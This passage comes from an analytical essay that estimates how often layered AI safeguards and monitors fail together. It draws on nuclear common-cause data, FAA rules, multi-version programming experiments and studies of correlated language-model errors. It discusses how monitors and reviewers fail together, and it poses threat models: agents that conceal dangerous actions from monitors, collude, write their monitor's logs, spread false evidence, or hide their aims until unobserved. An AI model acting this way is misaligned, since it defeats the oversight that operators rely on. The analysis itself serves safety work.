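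*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives these fractions for American reactors. From 2006 to 2020, electric pumps had about 340 independent failures to start and four common-cause events. Rescaled to groups of two pumps, the record amounts to about 1.35 shared failures out of 146, or 0.9%. The counts are fractional partly because analysts count ambiguous events, such as those in which pumps were degraded but still running, as a fraction of an event.

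A record with so few shared failures is weak evidence, so Ma and Kvarfordt combined it with a prior drawn from all kinds of equipment. The prior counts as about 23 additional failures, of which 0.47 were shared:

(1.35 + 0.47) ÷ (146 + 23) = 1.1%

The average for pairs of all kinds was 2% in the records for 1997–2015, down from 4% for 1991–2005. The highest estimate was 15%, for extreme environmental conditions clogging the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. These screens can fail together because a mass of sea grass can reach all of them at once.

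The example's lifetime bound would be 14% if its safeguards shared as few failures as the average pair of reactor components, and 54% if they shared as many as the screens. But there is no good reason to expect filters and monitors for AI agents to resemble either. AI developers have no comparable record, so the 10% in the example is an assumption.

Even the nuclear industry is recording fewer common-cause events. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 in the five years from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it makes the shared fraction harder to estimate.

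When one pump fails and inspectors find that its twin works, the cause may still be shared, so the NRC tells its analysts not to reduce the estimated risk based on that finding. If 2% of failures are shared, the twin will work after 98% of failures, so finding that it works is almost no evidence against a common cause. Similarly, one monitor catching an action that another missed doesn't show that the two are independent.

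Analysts also shouldn't use the shared fraction to represent dependencies they already know about. If both safeguards run on one server, the server's failure belongs in the fault tree as its own event. Ma and colleagues make this distinction for digital control systems, where redundant copies of a program can fail together, but one failed controller can also disable several different machines.

### Why independently written programs fail together

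Installing a second copy of a safeguard protects against a broken wire but not against a design mistake, because both copies contain the mistake. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, explains that nuclear protection systems commonly use channels of different design for this reason. For software, a natural approach is to have separate teams each write a program to the same specification. If the teams never speak to each other, their mistakes might seem independent.

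In *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe a program as failing on a fixed set of inputs. The uncertainty is about which input will arrive next. Two programs fail together when the next input is in both of their failure sets.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that such programs will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a team working alone writes a program that fails on it. Two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over all the inputs, weighted by how often each one arrives:

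P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the chance that a single program fails. If failures were independent, the chance that two programs both fail would be the square of E[θ]. The extra term is the variance, the average squared distance between an input's difficulty and the mean. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* states that "everything depends upon a key variance term". The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

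The same reasoning applies to the example's safeguards. Suppose that one dangerous action in ten is disguised, and that each safeguard misses 10% of the disguised actions and none of the others. Each then misses 1% overall. Both miss the same action with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or ten times the product of the two miss rates, which gives a lifetime risk of 39%. For any given disguised action, the safeguards fail independently. They are dependent overall because a miss by the first shows that the action was disguised, and disguised actions are harder for the second as well.

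The average also holds only for the mix of actions used to calculate it. An attacker who discovers the disguise can use it every time, and so could an agent that deliberately conceals what it is doing. Every action is then a hard one, 1 in 100 gets past both safeguards, and the chance of at least one failure in 500 attempts is 99.3%.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. For methods A and B,

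P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two methods with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of the agent's dangerous actions involve code and half involve payments. A safeguard that is weak on code misses 1.8% of the dangerous code actions and 0.2% of the dangerous payment actions, or 1% overall. A second safeguard used with it can have the same weakness or the opposite one.

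| Second safeguard | Both miss | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Also weak on code | 1 in 6,100 | 7.9% |
| Equally good at both | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% |
| Weak on payments | 1 in 28,000 | 1.8% |

Opposite weaknesses also help against attackers. In the last row, a dangerous action has the same chance of getting past both safeguards whether it involves code or payments, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. In the first row, an attacker who sticks to code doubles the chance of success.

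Such a gain is possible in the model, but a particular pair of methods may not achieve it. Two methods can look very different to their designers and still fail on the same inputs. Developers would have to measure the covariance before claiming a lifetime bound below 4.9%.

### The FAA's independence rule

The FAA circular puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Since no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer can't rely on a backup that might fail from the same cause as the main system. The circular's list of possible shared causes includes a local fire, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in requirements or maintenance.

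The rule also prohibits any common cause that affects both a component and the provisions meant to contain its failure. According to the circular, an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal can defeat the monitor. An AI agent that writes the log its monitor reads presents a similar problem.

If the developers in the example can't show that their safeguards are independent, they would get credit for only one under a strict application of the rule. The expected number of failures over five years would then be five, and the lifetime bound would be 99.3%. A second safeguard that shares 10% of its misses with the first would lower the bound to 42%, but developers can claim that reduction only if they know the share is 10%. The FAA's rule doesn't require such a number, and it suits aircraft because engineers can trace separate wires and power supplies. It would rule out most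 claims of redundancy for AI safeguards, whose common weaknesses may lie in their training.

### Shared weaknesses of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. They consider seven:

- *RLHF* trains a model on human ratings of its answers.
- *RLAIF* uses ratings from another AI system.
- *Weak-to-strong training* has a weaker supervisor teach a more capable model.
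- *Debate* trains AI systems to argue opposing sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- *Iterated amplification* has a human split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems to do the whole task.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

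They then judge which techniques have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models become deceptive early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
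| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training take the fewest resources to adopt, and they share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a common foundation. All three methods refine a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and they depend on feedback from someone who can recognise a good answer. This is a plausible reason to expect little extra protection from combining them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only condition in the table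 that defeats both is dangerous generalisation.

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, which they call exploratory and uncertain, and their text sometimes disagrees with their table. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting both would give it four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines their claim that it is among the techniques with the fewest.

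A more basic difficulty is that a shared condition doesn't determine how often two techniques fail together. Suppose each of two techniques fails 1% of the time, and only under one condition that affects both. If the condition is rare (2% of cases) but serious, and each technique then fails half the time, both fail in 0.5% of cases. If it is common (50% of cases) but mild, and each then fails 2% of the time, both fail in only 0.02%. The table would look the same in both situations, although joint failures are 25 times as frequent in the first. The ratings can help find possible common causes, but β can't be calculated from them.

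Most of the techniques also shape the model itself, so they affect how often the agent attempts something dangerous. They are not safeguards in the sense used in the example deployment. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and similar controls, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from these techniques. Even with such controls, a single cause could affect every branch of the example's fault tree. A deceptive agent might attempt more dangerous actions and also hide them from both safeguards.

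### Which kinds of separation help

Running two monitors on different servers, with different power supplies and credentials, prevents one outage or one stolen password from disabling both, and makes it harder for a failure in one to spread to the other. But if both monitors were trained to overlook the same kind of action, separating them won't stop both from missing it.

Some evidence from reactors suggests that distance weakens common causes. The NRC's preliminary review of 341 common-cause events found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Its analysts therefore multiply the usual shared fractions by 0.1 when they consider failures across units. If the developers in the example could similarly cut the shared fraction from 10% to 1%, the lifetime bound would fall from 42% to 9.4%.

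Buying from different suppliers is less reliable because, as the NRC points out, a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the packing that seals the pumps failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The pumps were driven differently but had similar packing. Two AI monitors from different companies may likewise share an underlying model or much of their training data. How strongly different models' errors coincide has to be measured.

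Safeguards that use different information or act in different ways are less likely to fail on the same actions. For example, a monitor could read the agent's commands while a second safeguard withholds the password needed to delete live data. A cleverly worded command might get past the monitor, but the agent would still lack the password. A human check adds less if the reviewer sees only the monitor's summary, because the summary will omit anything the monitor overlooked.

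The people who maintain both safeguards can also be a common cause of failure. When Ma and Kvarfordt sorted common-cause events by the defence that could have prevented them, changes to maintenance ranked first, ahead of diverse equipment. If one team updates both AI safeguards on the same day from the same list of known attacks, both safeguards will share any gap in the list. Separate teams and staggered updates would reduce that risk.

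A mediocre but independent safeguard can reduce risk more than an excellent one that resembles the first. In the example with a 10% shared fraction, the second safeguard misses 11% of the dangerous actions that get past the first. An independent safeguard that misses 11% of all dangerous actions would protect equally well, and one that misses 5% would lower the lifetime bound from 42% to 22%. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same situations as the others.

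To find out whether two safeguards fail independently, developers can run both on the same dangerous actions and count how many get past both. In 10,000 such actions, they should expect one joint miss if the safeguards are independent and about 11 if the shared fraction is 10%. The test needs to include hard actions in realistic proportions, since almost any pair would look independent on easy actions alone.

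## Measured dependence between AI models' failures

Researchers have often measured how frequently separately written programs, or AI models from different developers, fail on the same input. They have rarely counted how often two AI safeguards miss the same dangerous action, which is a similar measurement.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

By the early 1980s, Airbus and the Swedish railways were using pairs of separately written programs in critical equipment. Calculations of the benefit usually assumed that such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

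Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program read radar echoes and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, producing 241 true-or-false results for each input. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and checked the results against a program that had already passed several million.

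The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them failed on fewer than one test in 1,000. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The lifetime bound depends on the chance that a second program fails on an input on which the first failed, rather than on the finding that there were ten times as many coincidences as expected. Knight and Leveson's counts give a chance of about 1.8% for a second program picked at random, compared with 0.05% under independence. The 1.8% is close to the 2% of failures that pairs of reactor components share on average. If the safeguards in the example deployment shared 1.8% of their misses, its lifetime bound would be 13% instead of 4.9%.

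Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them. Many other pairs never failed on the same test.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but missed one possible arrangement. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, developers who test and repair two safeguards separately could lower both miss rates while raising the fraction of misses the safeguards share.

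The experiment had limits. The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and a program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, even if its launch decision was right. Proponents of redundant programs attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had claimed only that redundant programs may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts.

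### AI agents as the programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the experiment | 27 | 48 |
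| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 126 | 115 |

Most of the agents' failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Programs written in different languages often failed on the same inputs: of the 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 had exactly the same failing inputs.

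Ron and colleagues also simulated every possible group of three programs, with each group deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This overstates the benefit somewhat, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173. Voting can overrule one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

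The experiment covers only one specification, with one program from each combination. The specification has been public since 1986, so the models may have seen it, or solutions to it, during training.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, cover much more ground, with 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models and five languages. Their method compares two programs at a time. If one fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, independent failures would overlap on an average of

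F₁ × F₂ ÷ T

tests. The researchers then calculate how many standard deviations the real overlap is above this average. It was 2.0 on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is a bad sign for safeguards, because their rare misses probably come from unusual inputs too.

Majority voting among five programs raised the proportion of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Most of the 12 models were small or dated by 2026, and the researchers excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for models, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest models or to other kinds of work.

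### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer to a question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines this in more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did accurate models from different companies.

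Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two unrelated models may both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

It also has little direct use for safeguards. It covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. A monitor can miss a dangerous action only by letting it through, so two monitors that both miss an action always "agree", whether this happens once a year or every day.

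Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers right answers as well:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with three wrong options. They would both be right on 81% of questions by chance and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.52, about halfway between independence and complete agreement. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

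Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Nogueira and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, with programs by stronger models failing less like those of other models. The tasks were different, but the way they measured overlap may also be responsible, because their score falls when one program fails much more often than the other. If two programs each fail only the same one of 30 tests, the score is 5.4. If the second program also fails five other tests, the score drops to 2.0, although the first program's only failure is still shared. Strong models have fewer failures than weak ones, so their scores would tend to be lower even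 if all their failures were shared. It remains unclear whether better models will make more independent safeguards.

Both 2025 studies found that these similarities distort the verdicts of AI judges, which are models that mark other models' answers. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If the program that marks the example's 30,000 test tasks is related to the agent, it could overlook dangerous actions for the same reason.

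### Questions that defeat every model

Pairwise measurements are not enough when a system has three or more safeguards. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong.

Chen compared this with predictions from the pairwise correlations. The simplest prediction assumes that a model's success depends on a score that has a bell-shaped distribution and is partly shared by all the models. It gives 2.1%. A more elaborate version that uses each pair's correlation separately gives 2.3%. The observed rate was more than twice either prediction.

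The reason is that pairwise figures don't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose that three models are each wrong half the time, and that any two of them are independent. All three could still be wrong together at quite different rates:

| How the third model behaves | All three wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong whenever exactly one of the others is wrong | never |
| Independent of both the others together | 1 in 8 |
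| Wrong whenever the others are both right or both wrong | 1 in 4 |

A test of any two models would give the same result in every row.

Chen thinks a small set of problems that every model gets wrong probably explains the mathematics result. Suppose 5% of questions are of this kind, and each model independently misses 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of questions. With ten models, the share that all of them miss is almost exactly 5%, and adding more models can't bring it below 5%. A prediction from a bell-shaped score would keep falling towards zero as models were added. In Chen's data, that prediction was accurate for two models but became steadily worse as the group grew.

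The evidence rests on only 17 failures in 330 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. If five of those 17 questions had faulty answer keys, the rate would fall to about 3.7%. Chen also had to re-mark all the answers because an earlier marking program misread answers from long-winded models. An earlier version of the analysis used the wrong kind of correlation, which made the gap look like a factor of 32.

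Other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Models | Questions that all got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |

The seemingly reassuring result in the last row may be due to the multiple-choice format. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and asked for written answers, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. When dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one will often be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make the models' failures look more independent than they are.

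### Voting, routing and blocking

A system that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong. On the mathematics problems, this limited accuracy to 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. A perfect router would reach that limit by sending each question to a model that answers it correctly, if there is one.

Real routers did far worse. Chen tried four of them on a different set of questions with 15 models, and the best captured about 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from none. One router was itself a language model, and it sent every question to the same model. Majority votes among three models were on average less accurate than the best of the three, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, though, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three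 answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

A group of safeguards can avoid the problem of weak members if any one of them can block an action on its own, as in the example deployment. A weak safeguard then can't overrule a strong one, although it can add false alarms. Only actions that all the safeguards miss get through, so the group's miss rate is exactly the rate at which they all fail together, which is the quantity Chen measured.

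Testing two safeguards together directly measures how often both fail. If there are more than two, developers have to test the whole group together. Suppose 1 dangerous action in 1,000 could defeat every safeguard they might add. The agent's 500 attempts at dangerous actions would then produce at least 0.5 expected failures, and the lifetime risk would be at least 39% however many safeguards developers added.

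It would help to know which models fail differently before collecting thousands of failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, look for signs of these differences in the models' ordinary writing. They used a file compressor to compare 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two answers with similar structure take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then subtracted the similarity that would remain if the characters in each answer were shuffled, so that length and common letters didn't affect the result.

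Models that wrote less alike by this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22, and was about half as strong when they used one of the better measures of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave slightly fewer wrong majority answers, 11.4 per 100 questions compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups.

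A developer could use this method to shortlist models for a second monitor, since it needs no examples of dangerous actions. The method can't provide a shared fraction for the lifetime bound. Tieman and Markou tested single answers to questions with known solutions and left tool-using agents for later work.

### Reviewers with the same false evidence

Even very different models can fail together if they all rely on the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, by He and Yu, describes an agent that proposes to delete a copy of a database. A faulty usage meter wrongly shows that nobody is using the copy. Three AI reviewers that see only the meter may well approve the deletion, even if different companies built them. A reviewer that checks the network traffic would see that people are still connected.

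He and Yu count the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to get an action approved. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of them read the same meter, the count is one, because a fault in that meter could affect all three. Adding reviewers doesn't raise the count if three approvals are still enough, because the same three can still approve the action. To raise it, the developers would have to give some reviewers a different source or require more approvals.

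In their simulation, two of three reviewers had to approve, and a fault had corrupted one source of evidence.

| Reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% |

These figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from measurements of AI models. He and Yu programmed each simulated reviewer to accept false evidence with a fixed, high probability. If that probability is 94%, at least two of three reviewers accept it 99% of the time, and giving them different model names doesn't change that rate. He and Yu have specified 120 tasks for trying the same comparison on real models, but they report no results from them.

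Experiments with real models suggest that false evidence spreads. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent in a group held part of the evidence, and the group could work out the facts by sharing it honestly. One deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence was enough to do serious damage. Honest agents repeated its false claims, sometimes after the deceptive agent had left the group. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less confident in the false answer but didn't lead it to the right answer.

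An agent may also defer to another even when it has good evidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines a single handoff, in which the second agent receives a wrong answer from the first along with enough evidence to answer correctly. The second agent sometimes cited the correct evidence in its reasoning but still adopted the wrong answer. When two safeguards run in sequence, this is a reason to hide the first one's verdict from the second. Otherwise, a miss by the first could cause a miss by the second, even if the two would have failed independently when working alone.

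### What carries over to safeguards

None of these experiments provides a shared fraction that developers could put into the example's calculation. One reason is that benchmark errors are common, which limits how far the rate of joint failure can exceed the rate independence predicts. If two models are each wrong on 40% of questions, independence predicts that both will be wrong on 16%. They can't both be wrong on more than 40%, which is 2.5 times the prediction. For two safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous actions, the limit is 100 times. A moderate ratio on a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a very large one for safeguards.

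Benchmark errors are also harmless, and nobody is trying to cause them, so an average over benchmark questions doesn't account for an attacker or a deceptive agent that repeats whatever gets past both safeguards.

However, the models in these experiments all answered the same questions from the same text. A monitor and a password restriction may well be more independent than any two language models, but methods that look different can still overlap. Researchers had proposed "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a separate layer of protection from training the model to refuse. Goel and colleagues mention a finding that the two work in much the same way.

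Separate development is poor evidence of independence, and this finding does carry over. Failures still overlapped considerably when the students, companies, programming languages or prompts were different. The overlap also varied so much between pairs that an average from one group of models is a poor guide to the overlap between a particular pair of safeguards.

### Measuring the shared fraction for a pair of safeguards

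To get a usable figure, developers would have to test the safeguards themselves, on dangerous actions like those the agent might attempt. Since each safeguard misses only 1% of them, most of the results would say nothing about shared misses. It is more efficient to concentrate on what the first safeguard lets through:

1. Collect dangerous actions from realistic tasks, with hard and disguised ones in realistic proportions.
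2. Run the first safeguard on all of them and keep the actions it misses.
3. Run the second safeguard on those, without showing it the first one's verdict.
4. Divide the number that both miss by the number that the first missed.

The result is the chance that the second safeguard misses what the first has missed. Subtracting the second safeguard's ordinary miss rate gives roughly the shared fraction β.

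This saves a lot of work if the second safeguard is a human check, because the reviewers would need to see only about 1,000 of the 100,000 dangerous actions. The developers should mix these with plenty of harmless actions, because reviewers who know that every action is dangerous will be unusually alert.

The table shows how many actions such a test needs. The bounds use the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate, and they still assume 500 dangerous attempts in five years.

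| Dangerous actions tested | Missed by the first | Missed by both | Lifetime bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 11 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 8.1% |

The last two rows show typical results for safeguards that really are independent. Even then, 10,000 dangerous actions support a bound of only 21%, and 100,000 do not quite bring it close to the 4.9% that assuming independence gives. Developers need even more actions if the actions are variants of a few hundred scenarios. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, makes the same point about aircraft software. When the required failure rate is extremely low, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

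The developers should also report the result for each kind of action, because a pair that shares 2% of its misses overall might share half of its misses on one kind of action.

If many developers published such counts, newcomers could combine them with a smaller test of their own, as nuclear analysts do with records from other plants. They would need the results for individual pairs as well as the average. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average of 1.8% would have been a very poor estimate for the two programs that failed on the same 323 tests.

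## Repeated use of one system and of many copies

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month. How likely is it to cause one within five years? The formula for independent periods gives

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

That answer is right if each month is a new draw with the same odds. But suppose the system's goals are either safe or dangerous from the day its developers switch it on, with a 5% chance that they are dangerous, and that a system with dangerous goals causes a catastrophe within weeks. The risk is then 5% after one month and still 5% after five years, because any catastrophe would happen in the first month.

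Whether risk compounds over time depends on whether the periods are independent. The type of uncertainty is a reasonable first guide, since one might expect aleatory risk, such as the monthly draw, to compound and epistemic risk, such as doubt about the system's goals, not to, but it doesn't settle the question.

Chance may act only once, for example if random settings at the start of training decide whether a model turns out to be dangerous. Risk can also accumulate through ignorance alone. Suppose a model always answers a given question the same way, so that no chance is involved, but 1% of its answers are dangerous and nobody knows which. Each new, unrelated question then carries a 1% risk, and 100 of them carry a 63% risk of at least one dangerous answer. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two categories are too coarse to cover everything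 that machine-learning researchers use them to describe.

### Ten years at 5% a year

Four hypothetical systems each have a 5% chance of failing in any given year, as judged on the day they enter service. Each can fail in more than one year unless its description rules that out. They differ only in how failures in different years are related.

| System | Chance of any failure in ten years | Average number of bad years, if there are any |
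|---|---|---|
| Half of all such systems have one hidden fault, which strikes in a random year and which engineers then repair | 50% | 1 |
| The years are independent | 40% | 1.2 |
| There is a half chance that the annual risk is 10%, and otherwise it is zero | 33% | 1.5 |
| There is a 5% chance of a flaw that shows every year, and otherwise the system never fails | 5% | 10 |

The 33% is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰). However the years are related, the ten-year risk is between 5% and 50%. It is at least 5% because the ten years include the first one, and at most ten times 5% by the union bound.

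An analyst who knows only the annual figure can therefore claim a bound of 50% and nothing lower. Independence would justify 40%. So would a weaker assumption, which is that the system has some constant annual risk, that the years are independent given that risk, and that 5% is the average over what it might be. The chance of surviving ten years is (1 − p)¹⁰, and a graph of this against p curves upward. The average of two points on such a curve lies above the curve at their midpoint:

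(0.9¹⁰ + 1¹⁰) ÷ 2 = 67%, while 0.95¹⁰ = 60%

Uncertainty about a constant rate thus always makes survival more likely than compounding the average rate would suggest.

### What survival shows about the rate

A system that has run for years without failing probably has a lower failure rate than its developers first feared. To see by how much, let p be the unknown annual risk, with average μ and variance σ². The chance that the system survives the first year and fails in the second is the average of (1 − p)p, which is μ − μ² − σ². Dividing by the chance of surviving the first year, 1 − μ, gives the risk in the second year for a system that got through the first:

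(μ − μ² − σ²) ÷ (1 − μ) = μ − σ² ÷ (1 − μ)

A year without failure lowers the expected annual risk by the variance of the possible failure rates divided by the chance of surviving the year. If the developers already know the rate, the variance is zero and they learn nothing about it from a year without failure. If the rate is equally likely to be 10% or zero, the variance is 0.0025 and the expected risk falls from 5% to 4.7%. If the expected risk is also 5% but the system fails either every year or never, the variance is 0.0475, the largest possible with that average, and the expected risk falls to zero.

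The same step applies again after each further year, with a new average and variance.

| Years without a failure | Independent years | Half chance of a 10% rate | Every year or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 4.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.6% | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.1% | 0 |

The developers have become more confident that they have the harmless version, but the system itself hasn't become any safer. Similarly, in a batch of light bulbs of mixed quality, the failure rate of the bulbs still burning drops over time because the bad ones burn out first, even though no bulb improves.

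For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that the expected hazard rate after t hours without a failure is 1/t. This rate halves each time the failure-free record doubles, so the first failure-free year is far more informative than the twentieth.

Risk can rise as a system survives longer. In the table of four systems, the single hidden fault must cause a failure within ten years if it exists. After nine years without a failure, there is still a 9.1% chance that the fault exists and will cause a failure in the tenth year. This is nearly double the original risk of 5%.

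### When survival shows little

A clean record is evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would have been less likely to produce it than a safe one. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of having a flaw that causes a failure only in an unusual situation, which arises in one year out of 100. Ten years without a failure would lower the chance that the agent has the flaw from 50% to 47.5%.

The developers can learn more by checking whether the situation ever arose. If it didn't, they learned nothing from the ten years and the chance is still 50%. If it arose once and the agent handled it, they can rule the flaw out. Counting encounters with unusual conditions is therefore much more informative than counting years, at least for conditions the developers can name in advance.

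Millions of uneventful miles in one city are weak evidence about a hazard that exists only in another. As Waymo expands its driverless taxi service to 15 American cities, with more to come, its cars keep meeting unexpected situations that they have no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

An agent with hidden aims is harder to assess from its record. If it would act on those aims only once nobody could stop it, it behaves exactly like a harmless agent until then. Both agents are equally likely to produce a clean record, so a clean record can't distinguish them. Years of good behaviour can even increase the danger if they persuade the developers to remove the human check that was restraining the agent.

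### Fewer bad lifetimes, more failures in each

Each of the four systems averages half a bad year per decade. Dependence between years changes how the bad years are distributed among lifetimes, but not their average number.

In the example deployment, the agent attempts about 500 dangerous actions in five years, and independent safeguards let 1 in 10,000 of them through. Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the two safeguards share a lasting flaw, so that both miss the same 1% of dangerous actions. Neglect all other failures. A flawed deployment can expect five failures and a sound one none, so the average is

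0.01 × 5 = 0.05 expected failures

exactly as before. But the chance of at least one failure is now only

0.01 × (1 − exp(−5)) = 1.0%

| | Independent failures | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At least one | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| At least three | 1 in 50,000 | 0.9% |
| At least five | 1 in 400 million | 0.6% |

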